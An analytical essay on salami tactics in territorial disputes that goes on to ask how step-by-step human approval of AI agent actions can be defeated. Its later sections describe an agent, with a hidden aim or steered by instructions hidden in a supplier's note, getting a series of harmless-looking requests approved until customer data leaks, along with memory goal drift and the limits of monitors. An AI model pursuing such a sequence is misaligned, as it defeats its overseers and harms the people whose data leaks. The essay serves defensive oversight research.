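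Pakistan had claimed that the men on the peaks were Kashmiri militants. This may have made the first move safer, but it kept Pakistan from openly defending or supplying its own soldiers once India attacked. A handful of generals planned the operation, which fits Altman and Lee's emphasis on officers. People still dispute how much the generals told Sharif.

Britain in 1982 and India in 1999 fought hard, but almost entirely over the places they had lost. Britain did not attack the Argentine mainland, and India did not cross the Line of Control. This is a problem for models such as Fearon's, in which the defender has no response smaller than general war. The challengers were right that a general war over such places would be absurd, but they seem to have overlooked that the defender might fight a smaller one.

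### Attempts that nobody made

All these counts include only attempted seizures, so they leave out challengers that considered one and decided against it. In November 1977, when relations with Argentina were tense, Britain secretly sent a submarine and two frigates to the South Atlantic. Argentina did not attack. James Callaghan, then prime minister, later said that he had arranged for the Argentines to hear of the ships, but a British inquiry found no evidence that they had heard. The ships may have deterred an attack, or Argentina may not have been planning anything. In either case, the episode would not appear in a list of land grabs.

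Challengers also choose their targets, which raises their success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 places to seize. A seizure has an 80 percent chance of lasting in 20 of them and a 10 percent chance in the other 80. Challengers would succeed 80 percent of the time if they tried only the 20 easy places, but 24 percent of the time if they tried all 100. A high success rate may therefore mean that challengers are good at picking weak spots, not that a defender who resisted would lose.

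The same caution applies to Altman's observation that in the past century no third party has fired a shot to defend the victim of an island grab. This is discouraging for a country that relies on an ally to protect its outlying islands. But challengers may have avoided the islands that an ally would have defended, and presumably many of the victims had no ally that had clearly promised to defend them.

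Quiet concessions are also hard to count. Altman's 13 coerced cessions followed publicly declared threats, so the count understates coercion by excluding territory ceded after a private warning or by a weak government that expected a threat and gave way first. Some land grabs are probably missing as well, since a government that has lost a few hundred metres of mountainside may choose not to disclose it. Nobody knows which omission is larger, but coercion would have to be several times more common than it appears to overturn a ratio of nine to one.

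### Taiwan and the Baltic states

American defence planners often use "fait accompli" for something much bigger than a land grab. They mean a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, or a Russian invasion of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, that is over before the United States can intervene. The strategist Elbridge Colby has said that the toughest challenge for American defence strategy is defending vulnerable allies against a Chinese or Russian fait accompli.

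Kofman thinks this applies the term too broadly, because Taiwan and the Baltic states would certainly fight for their existence. Russia also has no open claim to Baltic territory. Planners have run many war games in which Russia seizes the Suwałki corridor, the strip of Polish and Lithuanian land that connects the Baltic states to the rest of NATO, but they have not explained why Russia would want it.

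Kofman thinks Russia is more likely to try to seize a small place near its border in Estonia or Latvia, or perhaps Svalbard, a Norwegian Arctic archipelago that a treaty keeps demilitarised. He considers even these seizures unlikely. Altman suggests planning for China to seize Itu Aba, Taiwan's island in the Spratlys, or Kinmen (which Schelling called Quemoy) and Mazu, close to the Chinese coast. Altman (2021) also argues in *The Future of Conquest* that the modern record makes an open invasion of the Baltic states unlikely. He expects China and Russia to doubt whether American alliances, designed with larger attacks in mind, extend to small territories.

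Planners have some reason to call a quick Chinese conquest of Taiwan a fait accompli. If China conquered the island before American forces arrived, Washington would have to accept the result or start a war to reverse it, which is the choice a fait accompli creates. Kim Il Sung hoped to put Truman in that position. But the choice would fall on the victim's ally, after the victim had fought and lost, so we can learn very little from Altman's data on land grabs about how such an attack would turn out.

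The argument from rarity is weaker. Kofman wrote in November 2020 that conquests of whole states had been exceedingly rare since the Second World War, and less than 16 months later Russian forces were advancing on Kyiv. The invasion shows that a government can attempt something that looks very unlikely from the historical record, especially if it expects the victim to collapse. It does not refute Kofman's doubts about attacks on American allies, because no ally had promised to fight for Ukraine.

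The choice of term affects what governments buy. A country that expects a rapid invasion will want forces that can sink a fleet or stop an armoured column. Kofman argues that more weapons of this kind would do little to discourage small seizures, because leaders who attempt them are mostly judging whether the other side cares enough about the place to fight. A garrison can help convince them that the other side would fight, but he thinks the benefit of adding troops shrinks quickly after the first few.

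## What can a defender do to stop the next step?

Britain recovered the Falklands and India recovered the heights at Kargil, but each had to fight a war to do it. A defender would rather discourage the step beforehand, or answer it with something much smaller than a war. Schelling, Maass and Altman have suggested several ways to do this, and the Philippines has been trying another since 2023. Most of these methods are supported more by reasoning than by tests, because there is little evidence to study when nobody takes the step.

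### Small penalties, carried out early

Schelling's main remedy is for the defender to divide its threat just as the challenger divides the forbidden act, so that each step brings a small penalty. A small penalty is more believable than a large one partly because carrying it out does the defender less harm. The defender also still has a reason to punish after the first offence, because penalties for early steps serve as a "lesson" that can deter later ones. If a single large threat fails to deter, carrying it out no longer protects anything.

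In the earlier example, a challenger took a territory in ten slices worth 10 each. The defender would lose 30 by carrying out its only threat, so it would never do so to save one slice. If the threat would inflict a loss of 100 on the challenger, but the challenger sees only a 5 percent chance of it at any one slice, it risks an expected loss of 5 to gain 10 and goes ahead. A penalty of only 12 would stop the challenger if it were 90 percent sure of suffering it, because its expected loss would then be 10.8. If the defender loses 3 by imposing this penalty, it comes out ahead as long as the penalty cuts the chance of losing the next slice by more than 30 percentage points.

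Schelling sees the same principle in ordinary institutions. Lenders usually collect a loan in instalments, and colleges set frequent examinations so that a student's failure does not depend on one decision at the end of the course. Criminologists have similarly found that the likelihood of getting caught generally deters offenders more than the length of the sentence does.

The other side must be able to see the penalty. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, said it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not yet decided how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have told whether a country had lost anything. Schelling thought the threat implausible for that reason.

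Both the act and the punishment must be divisible. In salami tactics the challenger has already divided the act, so the difficulty is usually finding a penalty small enough to use but large enough to deter the next step. If each slice in the example were worth 15 to the challenger, it would accept the penalty of 12 each time and keep going.

### Punishing the approach

Some acts do all their harm at once and cannot be divided into smaller steps. For these, Schelling suggests penalizing visible preparations, even if they do no damage in themselves. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog, for example, should threaten him with a modest punishment for each step he takes toward it. Laws against carrying a weapon work this way, and they also spare the authorities from having to prove what the carrier intended.

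Chubb observed that in the South China Sea, surveys have to come before patrols and construction. A government that feared another artificial island could announce penalties for any company that sent a survey ship or dredger to a disputed reef. The American export restrictions on the companies that built China's islands came years too late to prevent the construction.

Most preparations, however, also have innocent uses. Oceanographers survey the seabed too, and a government that punishes a survey looks petty and may be wrong about its purpose. The challenger can also prepare in a way the rule does not mention.

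### An occasional booby trap

Schelling suggests that a defender who cannot draw a clear line should sometimes respond even when it doesn't have to. In *The Art of Commitment* he compares this to placing a booby trap at random when one cannot buy a reliable tripwire. A defender that responded at random to one small step in five would let most incidents pass, but the challenger would have only about an 11 percent chance of completing ten steps unanswered.

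This remedy has the same weakness as the large threat it replaces, because the defender would still rather not respond to something trivial when the moment comes. Only a record of having done so will persuade the challenger that it will. Schelling himself doubted that a government that has to look responsible could appear impetuous forever. It would also have to explain to its allies and parliament why it ignored four patrols and attacked the fifth. This is the hardest of his three remedies to recommend, since a random response is as likely to hit a lost fishing boat as a deliberate probe.

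### Maass's five measures

Maass found five conditions that make salami tactics attractive, and *Salami Tactics* derives a countermeasure from each.

| What attracts the challenger | Countermeasure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation would hurt the defender | Make retaliation cheaper | Sanctions, cyber operations, a seizure of something elsewhere |
| The seizure would be hard to reverse | Prevent irreversible changes | Faster detection, fortified key points, plans to slow an intruder |
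| The seizure takes few resources | Raise its cost in advance | Local defences built where the challenger can see them |
| The defender does not expect further losses | Watch for a series | Deciding early which chain of small losses would reach a vital interest |
| The challenger expects further gains | Discourage those hopes | Formal alliances, clear warnings, holding a state responsible for its proxies |

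Maass ranks denial and a varied set of penalties above threats of military retaliation. Such a threat depends on the defender choosing to retaliate after the loss, and salami tactics work by making retaliation unattractive. Denial makes the seizure harder before the defender faces that choice, so the challenger has to decide whether to start a fight.

Suppose a challenger would gain 5 from a seizure, spend 1 on it, and lose 10 if the defender retaliated. If it thinks retaliation is 20 percent likely, it expects to come out 2 ahead. If fortifications raise its spending to 4, it expects to lose 1, even though it thinks retaliation is no more likely. To deter the challenger by threats alone, the defender would have to convince it that retaliation was more than 40 percent likely.

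Non-military penalties have a more mixed record. Maass suggests that sanctions may deter a challenger more than the possibility of war does, because the challenger can believe they will be imposed. But Putin probably expected sanctions in 2014 and annexed Crimea anyway. He also tried to deter further sanctions by restricting food imports from Europe and hinting that he might disrupt Europe's energy supplies or undermine the nuclear deal with Iran. Western governments had not spelled out the penalties beforehand, so Crimea is a poor test of whether a clear threat made in advance would work. It does suggest that sanctions will not protect a place the challenger values highly.

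Denial is expensive in the places where salami tactics are most likely. If a defender has ten islets worth 2 each, a garrison for each islet costs 1, and each unguarded islet has a 20 percent chance of being seized, then guarding all ten would cost 10 and prevent an expected loss of 4. The spending makes sense only if losing an islet would lead to larger losses, which the defender often cannot know. Maass acknowledges this dilemma and leaves governments to decide which places are worth the investment.

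### A few soldiers on a rock

A tripwire seems to solve the cost problem, since a small force is cheap. Altman thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter faits accomplis. A challenger that wants to take something without a war looks for a place it can take without shooting anybody, and soldiers stationed there remove that option. Altman considers the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkaku Islands a serious vulnerability. He also warns governments that evacuate their outposts in the Spratlys for a storm to return quickly, because China could move in without firing a shot. Pakistan did much the same at Kargil when Indian troops left their posts for the winter.

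Altman lists some risks of putting troops on a disputed island. The move is itself a fait accompli and may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Japan's chance to do it safely shrinks as China grows stronger. An ally's soldiers may not deter the challenger as much as American soldiers would, but the United States may not think the place worth risking its own troops.

Schelling's confidence that a government could not ignore the deaths of such troops came largely from West Berlin, where the Allies kept about 12,000 men. Reiter and Poast (2021) dispute this example in *The Truth About Tripwires*, arguing that the garrison had no attack to deter because Eastern archives opened since Schelling wrote contain no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev planned to invade. That inference goes a little far. The garrison may have made invasion so unthinkable that the Soviets never discussed it, and the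 archives cannot show what they would have discussed without Western troops in the city.

Reiter and Poast also point out that a government may not fight back when its troops are killed. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, and President Roosevelt did not retaliate. The United States eventually withdrew from Beirut after losing troops there in 1983, and from Somalia after losing more in Mogadishu in 1993. An attacker that expects a response may still strike if it thinks it can finish quickly and then fortify its position.

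Reiter and Poast's main evidence comes from Korea. When Kim Il Sung asked for Stalin's support in March 1949, Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there might be 20,000, compared with a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion the following April, stressing that it had to be over before the Americans could organise a response. They conclude that a force deters only when it is large enough to affect the fighting.

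In the year the American troops withdrew, the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won in China. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause the war. Their other main case, a British force that might have kept Germany out of Belgium in 1914, is hypothetical because Britain never sent one.

Survey researchers have tested whether the public would react as Schelling expected. *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), by Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave in Good Authority, describes an online experiment with 1,200 people. Each read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and the researchers randomly varied 15 details. The table gives the approximate effect of some of these details on support for American intervention.

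| Detail of the scenario | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the victim's country, compared with none | +3 |
| A few thousand US troops, compared with none | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | +5 |
| Even odds of success, compared with near-certain success | −6 |
| Success unlikely, compared with near-certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −8 |
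| More than 10,000 US casualties expected, compared with several hundred | −17 |

In these scenarios, American troops were present as a tripwire, but nobody had attacked them. When Ward and Musgrave did include such attacks in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, support for escalation still rose only modestly. Deaths may matter more once a leader has made a promise. Reiter and Poast cite an experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz in which Americans disapproved more strongly of a president who backed down from a threat if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting.

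Other researchers are more favourable to tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism lets even a small force bind the government that sent it. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) found in data since the Second World War that an American ally faced fewer challenges when more of the American forces in its region were stationed in its own country, and more challenges when those forces were only nearby. But the study measured the share of American military strength, which includes very large garrisons, so its result fits Reiter and Poast's argument as well as it fits Schelling's.

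Most of this dispute concerns invasions. A hundred soldiers cannot delay an army, but they can easily stop a dozen men with a flag from landing on a rock. A challenger that sends enough troops to defeat them is no longer taking a small step. A small garrison is therefore a form of denial against small steps, and it may work even if the public at home would not demand revenge. The Falklands show the limit of this. The British garrison there failed to hold the islands, and its defeat left Britain with no dead to avenge.

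### Filming the incidents

The Philippines cannot match China's ships, so in 2023 it began to publicise what they do. *Manila's Transparency Initiative* (Alegre) describes a campaign that publishes photographs and videos of Chinese actions and rebuts false accounts of them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the policy assumes that damage to China's reputation can influence it. Publicity also makes it harder for China to deny an incident and easier for Manila to win other countries' support.

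Manila's policy of publicising the incidents on video seems to have done more to win support than to change the situation at sea. The Diplomat's *The Philippines Should Take Note* (2024) reports that by July 2024, 61 percent of Filipinos wanted all Chinese vessels out of the disputed areas, and that Manila had signed defence agreements with several countries and won wide diplomatic support. We cannot tell how much of this the videos caused, since the incidents were also getting worse. The article found no meaningful change in the situation at sea. South China Morning Post's *Why Philippines should rethink its South China Sea name and shame game* reached the same conclusion, but added that the policy may have caught Beijing off guard at first.

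The publicity policy looks more successful only if it is judged by a narrower aim. Fulcrum's *Something Old, Something New* notes that the Philippine task force for the area said it had completed nearly all its humanitarian missions, and that the coast guard reported fewer and smaller Chinese ships. Both claims come from the agencies that run the policy. By Sato's count, the Chinese coast guard more than doubled its presence at Scarborough Shoal between 2024 and 2025, while the publicity continued. China might have sent even more ships without it, but the policy clearly did not stop the advance.

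China has also learned to publish its own footage. After a brawl between small boats at Second Thomas Shoal in July 2026, a Chinese state newspaper published *Footage obtained by Global Times shows how the Philippines distorts truth* (Fan and Chen, 2026), which said that the Filipinos struck first with paddles and poles. In October the same newspaper released film of a Philippine medical evacuation from the shoal. The Philippine coast guard said that Chinese ships had obstructed the evacuation and used water cannon. *Exclusive video shows Philippine medical evacuation near Ren’ai Jiao* (Feng, 2026), which uses the Chinese name for the shoal, said that China had permitted and supervised it. This account also implies that China already controls the shoal, since Filipinos would need its permission to evacuate a casualty.

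Manila has kept its transparency policy. In March 2026, national security adviser Eduardo Año, who had first proposed it, still described transparency as central to the national strategy (Lee-Brago, 2026, *NSA: Transparency to counter Chinese gray zone tactics*). Not all Filipino politicians agree. *Padilla, Tarriela trade fresh barbs over WPS messaging* (Apacible, 2026) reports that an AI-generated video from Chinese state media set off a public quarrel over the policy in July between a senator and the coast guard's spokesman. In September, experts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Viral moment for Manila showcases South China Sea dispute* (2026) still doubted that greater awareness of the Philippine case would bring concrete results.

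A video can establish who rammed whom, but the offender faces little penalty unless somebody acts on it. Showing voters every humiliation also makes it harder for a government to compromise, and draws attention to its inaction if it then does nothing.

### Taking something back

A defender that has lost a slice can try to reverse the loss or take something in return. Altman recommends concentrating on deterrence and reversal, since nobody can guard every outlying place. Acting quickly helps, as it did for Spain at Perejil, because the challenger has had less time to dig in and stake its prestige on staying.

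A defender can sometimes reverse a step without using force. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in north-western Italy, which France hoped to annex as a minor adjustment of the frontier. The French said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and it left. Schelling admired this because it gave the French nothing to shoot at. Each day without supplies hurt them a little more, and only they could end it, by withdrawing, so they had the last clear chance. It worked because the French army depended completely on the United States. China and Russia do not depend to that degree on the countries whose territory they want.

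A defender can respond to a seizure by occupying other territory instead of trying to retake what it lost. If China took only the largest of the Senkakus, Altman suggests, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still empty. This would give Japan an option between attacking and merely protesting, and China would have to decide whether to start the shooting. The Philippines did something similar when it grounded a ship at Second Thomas Shoal in response to China's occupation of Mischief Reef.

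An article by CEPA, a research institute in Washington, recommends this approach more broadly and urges Western countries to use salami tactics of their own against Russia. This can be hard, as one of its examples shows. In 2022 Lithuania restricted the transit of sanctioned goods to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, but then gave way under pressure. The article warns that too large a step will bring escalation. The approach also risks starting a series of seizures, as at Siachen and Kargil, where each side could describe its own seizure as an answer to the other's.

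### Mistaking an accident for a plan

All these remedies can go wrong if the small act was not part of a campaign. A helicopter may have strayed over the border by accident. If the defender punishes the crew as invaders, it wrongs them and may start the war it feared. Maass notes that leaders in a rivalry are prone to this error, since they tend to overestimate the other side's ambitions and to blame hostility for unwelcome acts that circumstances may have caused. Even a real seizure may be the work of an officer seeking promotion, as Altman and Lee found, and may not be followed by another.

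Schelling's divided threat is a partial answer, because it does not require the defender to judge intentions. A parking fine is the same whether the driver was careless or defiant, and it is too small to start a serious conflict. If the penalty is small and follows from a published rule, punishing an honest mistake does limited harm. The defender can therefore respond early, whereas a defender with only a large threat has to wait until it is sure.

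Small penalties also give the defender time to see whether intrusions recur. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its neighbour has begun a campaign. During a campaign, an intrusion would occur in 80 percent of months. Without one, honest error would still cause an intrusion in 10 percent of months. After one month with an intrusion, the defender should put the chance of a campaign at about 67 percent, and after two in a row, at about 94 percent. These figures assume that one mistake does not make another more likely. A faulty chart or a reckless local commander could cause a run of intrusions that the capital had not ordered. A patient challenger could also space out its intrusions to avoid such a run.

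The danger of accidental war may also be smaller than people fear. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, because leaders take care to keep a way out. But these governments were mostly cautious, so we can infer little from their record about how safe it would be to respond automatically to every trespass. Wars that start from a miscalculated seizure are different because both sides choose to fight. A defender that always leaves itself a way out may make those wars more likely by encouraging the challenger to expect it to give in.

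Penalizing each step works least well when both sides believe they are defending the status quo. China regards Philippine patrols at Scarborough Shoal as the intrusion and its own use of water cannon as the penalty. If each response is 20% more forceful than the last, the force used grows more than sixfold after ten responses. A fixed penalty avoids some of this escalation, but only if the other side accepts that it is a penalty and not a new encroachment.

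A defender can sometimes find out whether an intrusion was an honest mistake by accepting the excuse and asking the other side to act on it. A neighbour whose soldiers got lost will gladly take them home, and a government whose officials built something without permission can order them to remove it. But a deliberate challenger has to give up the slice or drop the excuse. At Mischief Reef, the Chinese embassy blamed low-level functionaries for the buildings, but China left them in place.

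## Does the same reasoning apply when an AI agent's actions are approved one at a time?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages and so on. Many agents pause before a consequential action so that a person or another program can accept or refuse it. The reviewer judges each action separately, and so may approve a series of small changes that add up to something nobody would have accepted as a whole.

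Few writers on AI agents connect step-by-step approval with salami tactics. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that operate computers, uses the phrase "salami slicing" to describe a user getting an agent to do harm through a series of routine requests, which the agent ought to refuse. Applying the idea to the opposite case, in which an agent proposes the steps and a person approves them, is mostly an inference from Schelling and Maass, who wrote about states.

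### Separate components with a shared memory

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed the "open agency model" as an alternative to a single AI agent that plans, possibly in secret, and carries out its own plans. People set the goal, and several generative models propose plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and separate agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, within limits on time and money. Monitors report the results so that people can revise the plan. One capable model could fill several roles, as long as the roles stay separate. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler leaves the choice of plan to people and argues that it would be hard for critics and monitors with opposing roles to collude with the planners.

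Each trip round this loop is a planning cycle. If each cycle kept nothing from the one before, an agency would find it very hard to pursue a campaign across several cycles. A reader's reply to *the open agency model* on the forum LessWrong describes a similar arrangement, in which systems run for a limited session and then clear any short-term data they no longer need.

Long projects need memory, however. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, expects AI systems to benefit from carrying knowledge and skills from one context to the next, and argues that this does not require a lasting self that wants to survive. That seems right, but memory can link separately approved actions even without such a self. For example, a note that an account now exists lets the next planner use that account. Deleting the note would not fully break the link, because the next planner could still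 find the account.

Drexler's limits on time and money also apply to each task. Five tasks can each stay within their limits and together do something nobody meant to allow.

### Five requests in five weeks

Suppose a company uses an open agency to maintain a sales dashboard, which an outside supplier hosts. Each week, the agency runs one planning cycle and sends an employee one request.

| Week | Request | Reason given | What the approver can see |
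|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the dataset of customer orders to a test area | Tests should not touch live records | The copy stays inside the company and is easy to delete |
| 2 | Create an account for the reporting program | Programs should not use an employee's login | The account cannot read customer data |
| 3 | Schedule a nightly job that sends summaries to the supplier | The dashboard is out of date every morning | The job sends only sales totals |
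| 4 | Let the reporting account read the whole test area | The job fails whenever a summary file moves | The account still cannot read the live records |
| 5 | Merge a change to the job's code so that it sends every file it can read | Staff forget to add new summaries to the list | One line replaces a list of file names |

After the fifth approval, the company sends its customers' names and orders to the supplier every night. The employee would have refused this if asked in the first week. But every reason given was true, and every check was accurate when the employee made it. The new account could not read customer data in week 2. The permission granted in week 4 allowed it to, and the request in week 5 did not mention customers.

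No customer records leak unless the employee approves all five requests, so comparing each new request with every earlier one, a pair at a time, would still reveal nothing wrong. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if some step requires several capabilities at once. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs cannot show this danger. The proof is deliberately simple, but it matters to developers who test components separately and then combine them.

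*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. The paper calls this a cumulative violation, because the approver can recognise it only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

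### What carries over

The employee judged each request against the current state of the system, which already included everything approved before, so letting an existing account read one more folder looked like a small change. The parent in Schelling's example did the same, comparing the child's wading with already standing in the water.

Earlier approvals also set precedents. Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" to AI. An organisation that relaxes a safeguard without bad consequences comes to treat the relaxed standard as normal. Approval software could make this automatic. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) suggests letting people approve similar actions in batches to spare them repeated requests, but one approval would then cover actions that nobody looks at individually.

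The threshold for refusing is often unclear too. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The cautious reviewer called 45 safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more often or less often, but they would still have room to disagree about what a company rule against "unnecessary" access forbids.

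Nearly every slice in a territorial campaign is hard to recover, but this is only partly true of an agent's approved actions. The company could easily have deleted the copy, the account or the job before the first night's transfer, but it could not have recalled the records afterwards. Old approvals also become harder to withdraw once other work depends on them, since the staff who read the dashboard each morning will complain if somebody deletes the account behind it.

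### Authority, consent and the reason for accepting

In the earlier example, Maass's inequality implied that the defender should fight over the first slice only if it was more than 56 percent sure that the rest would follow. The result is different for an employee deciding whether to refuse a request, because a state that resists a seizure may start a war, while the employee usually risks only a delay.

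Suppose instead that refusing an innocent request loses the company work worth 1, that the leak would do 1,000 in damage, and that a refusal would certainly prevent it. The employee should then refuse any request with more than a one in a thousand chance of leading to the leak. If employees approve such requests anyway, they do so because they suspect nothing or have no time to look, not out of fear.

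Turan treats a reviewer's attention as limited and simulates what happens when it runs out. In one version, the reviewer is reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer saw every action, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer saw 64 percent of all actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, which Turan did not test on people. If that assumption is roughly right, asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe, and an attacker can hide one harmful request behind many dull ones.

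People who approve an agent's actions also have a good reason to say yes, because most of the actions they approve do something useful, whereas a government gains nothing by losing a reef. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* notes that a coding agent adds little value if its user has to supervise every decision.

Approving an action also differs from facing a fait accompli because consent comes first. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a control system for groups of agents, intercepts each action after an agent produces it but before it is carried out. If the approver does nothing, the status quo holds, whereas inaction after a seizure helps the challenger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise describes people as inviting AI systems into critical decisions, even in war, partly because they fear that a rival is doing the same. The Smallholders in Hungary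 also consented to expelling their deputies, but only under duress.

An agent can still create a fait accompli by acting without asking. The same thing happens if the software does something other than what the person approved, which Hossain and colleagues call "approval laundering".

The approver in the dashboard example has another advantage, because nothing leaks unless all five requests are approved. A challenger that stops after taking four slices of territory keeps those four. If the employee had an independent 30 percent chance of noticing the danger at each request, all five would get through only about 17 percent of the time. The real chance would be higher, because the early requests contain few clues and whatever misled the employee once would probably do so again. Some harms, though, build up one approval at a time. An agent that gains access to one more system every week becomes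 a little more dangerous each time, which is much closer to losing territory.

### A harmful total that nobody planned

Maass's definition of salami tactics requires a rival with broad ambitions, but there may have been no such ambitions behind the five dashboard requests. Each request could have been an honest attempt to fix that week's problem, perhaps from a different model each time. But an agent with a hidden aim could also have planned the sequence, or an outsider could have planned it and fed the agent instructions, as in the invoice example. The requests would look the same in every case.

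Drexler argues that AI systems do not pursue goals of their own by default, because developers select them for performing tasks, not for surviving. He accepts that persistent goals can still arise from reinforcement learning, imitation of the people in the training data, design choices and commercial pressure. A written plan does not show whether a system has such goals, because a planner with a hidden aim could still write five sensible plans.

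*SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate computers, defines harm of this kind without referring to anyone's intentions. If I is the user's instruction and o₁ to oₙ are the screens the agent sees, the test requires

harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, ..., oₙ) = true

The test puts a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between them on separate pages. The instruction and each page are harmless on their own, but acting on all of them together harms the person the action is meant for. For example, one page might mention a guest's nut allergy, another might list nuts among a cake's ingredients, and a third might show that the cake is for that guest. An agent that orders the cake harms the guest without having planned to.

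Memory can produce a similar result over a longer period. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes goal drift, in which biases build up in an agent's memory and its behaviour moves away from the original instructions. Repeatedly summarising the memory can also remove detail. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, points out that nothing makes a system that compresses its memory keep safety limits that never come up until the agent breaks them. The dashboard agency might have started with an instruction to send the supplier only totals. Nothing in the first few weeks would have tested that limit, so it could easily have been dropped from the notes.

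Separating the components may not prevent this if they all read the same notes. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) warns that agents can take on drift from the context they inherit, and advises developers to monitor that context closely when several agents work on a long task.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that drift can also take hundreds or thousands of interactions and show no detectable anomaly at any one of them, so no single check would catch it. The survey cites simulations in which behaviour had changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though it treats this as a rough estimate. An agent with 100 interactions a day would reach that number in ten days. Other failures are sudden, and somebody watching only for gradual change would miss them. *The Horizon Gap* describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable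 models usually made a profit but occasionally fell into a loop from which they rarely recovered.

The people checking an AI agent's actions may also change their habits. Schelling also studied how many others must do something before a given person joins in. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies that work to people deciding whether to verify an AI system's output. When one person stops checking because most colleagues already have, it becomes easier for the next person to stop. An office could end up approving everything even though nobody decided that it should.

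### Which remedies survive

If nobody planned the steps, there is nobody to deter. Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into small penalties also matters less here, because a refusal is already a response small enough that the approver can be willing to use it.

His suggestion of responding at random works better with agents than with states, because a random audit harms nobody. If the company traced the full history behind one request in five, chosen at random, it would have a 67 percent chance of auditing at least one of the five dashboard requests. But an audit in the first three weeks would probably find nothing wrong, and the company would have only a 36 percent chance of auditing at least one of the last two requests.

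Denial also still works. Understanding AI points out that the coding agent Claude Code can reach only the files in the folder it is supposed to work in. If the company had blocked all transfers from the test area to the outside, customer data could not have leaked from there, whatever the employee approved. But the company would have had to think of that route in advance and refuse any later request to open it.

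Attention to preparatory acts seems the most useful of Schelling's remedies. Copying sensitive data, creating accounts and widening permissions do little damage in themselves but make later damage possible. Software can also recognise them easily. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists review at the wrong step as one way oversight can fail. In the dashboard example, a careful check of the code change would have come too late to reveal much unless the employee also looked up what the account could read.

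Most preparatory acts are innocent. Suppose agents make 10,000 such requests, ten of which belong to a harmful sequence, and a rule stops 90 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the rest. It stops nine harmful requests and about 500 innocent ones. If each stopped request takes 15 minutes to sort out, that is about 127 hours of work, which may be worthwhile to protect customer records but not a list of meeting rooms. Turan's automatic guard did far worse on a set of deliberately difficult actions, where it had to stop nearly every safe action to catch every dangerous one.

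An approver can reduce this problem by putting a time limit on each approval. If the copy of the customer orders had been set to delete itself after two weeks, it would have been gone before the agency asked to let the reporting account read the test area. Governments rarely have this option, because a neighbour that has surveyed a reef keeps the results.

Hossain and colleagues suggest giving the approver the history along with the request. Their system records which files came from which others, so a copy of restricted data stays restricted. For the code change in week 5, a system like this could report that the job would send files copied from the customer orders to an outside company. In tests, it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its record of what had accumulated. When it blocked suspicious actions automatically, one agent completed 100 of 120 innocent tasks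 instead of 104. When the system could monitor only part of the agents' activity, blocking every uncertain case reduced the completion of innocent tasks to about 77 percent.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) still lists as an open question whether monitors can catch a harmful sequence before an irreversible step when every action looks benign. This is harder when agents from several organisations work together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses agents that are harmless in most pairings but dangerous in one to prove that certifying agents individually cannot guarantee that a group of them is safe. A monitor that read every agent's context would help, but agents from different parties may each have only their own safeguards. The company could trace its files to the supplier but would not see what the supplier's agents did with them.

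## What does the evidence show about approving AI actions step by step?

The employee in the dashboard example approved five requests because each looked harmless and checking took time. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that real reviewers behave similarly. Most concern coding agents, which can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### Saying yes out of habit

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users accepted 93 percent of the tool's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 percent. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if only 3 percent were bad. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

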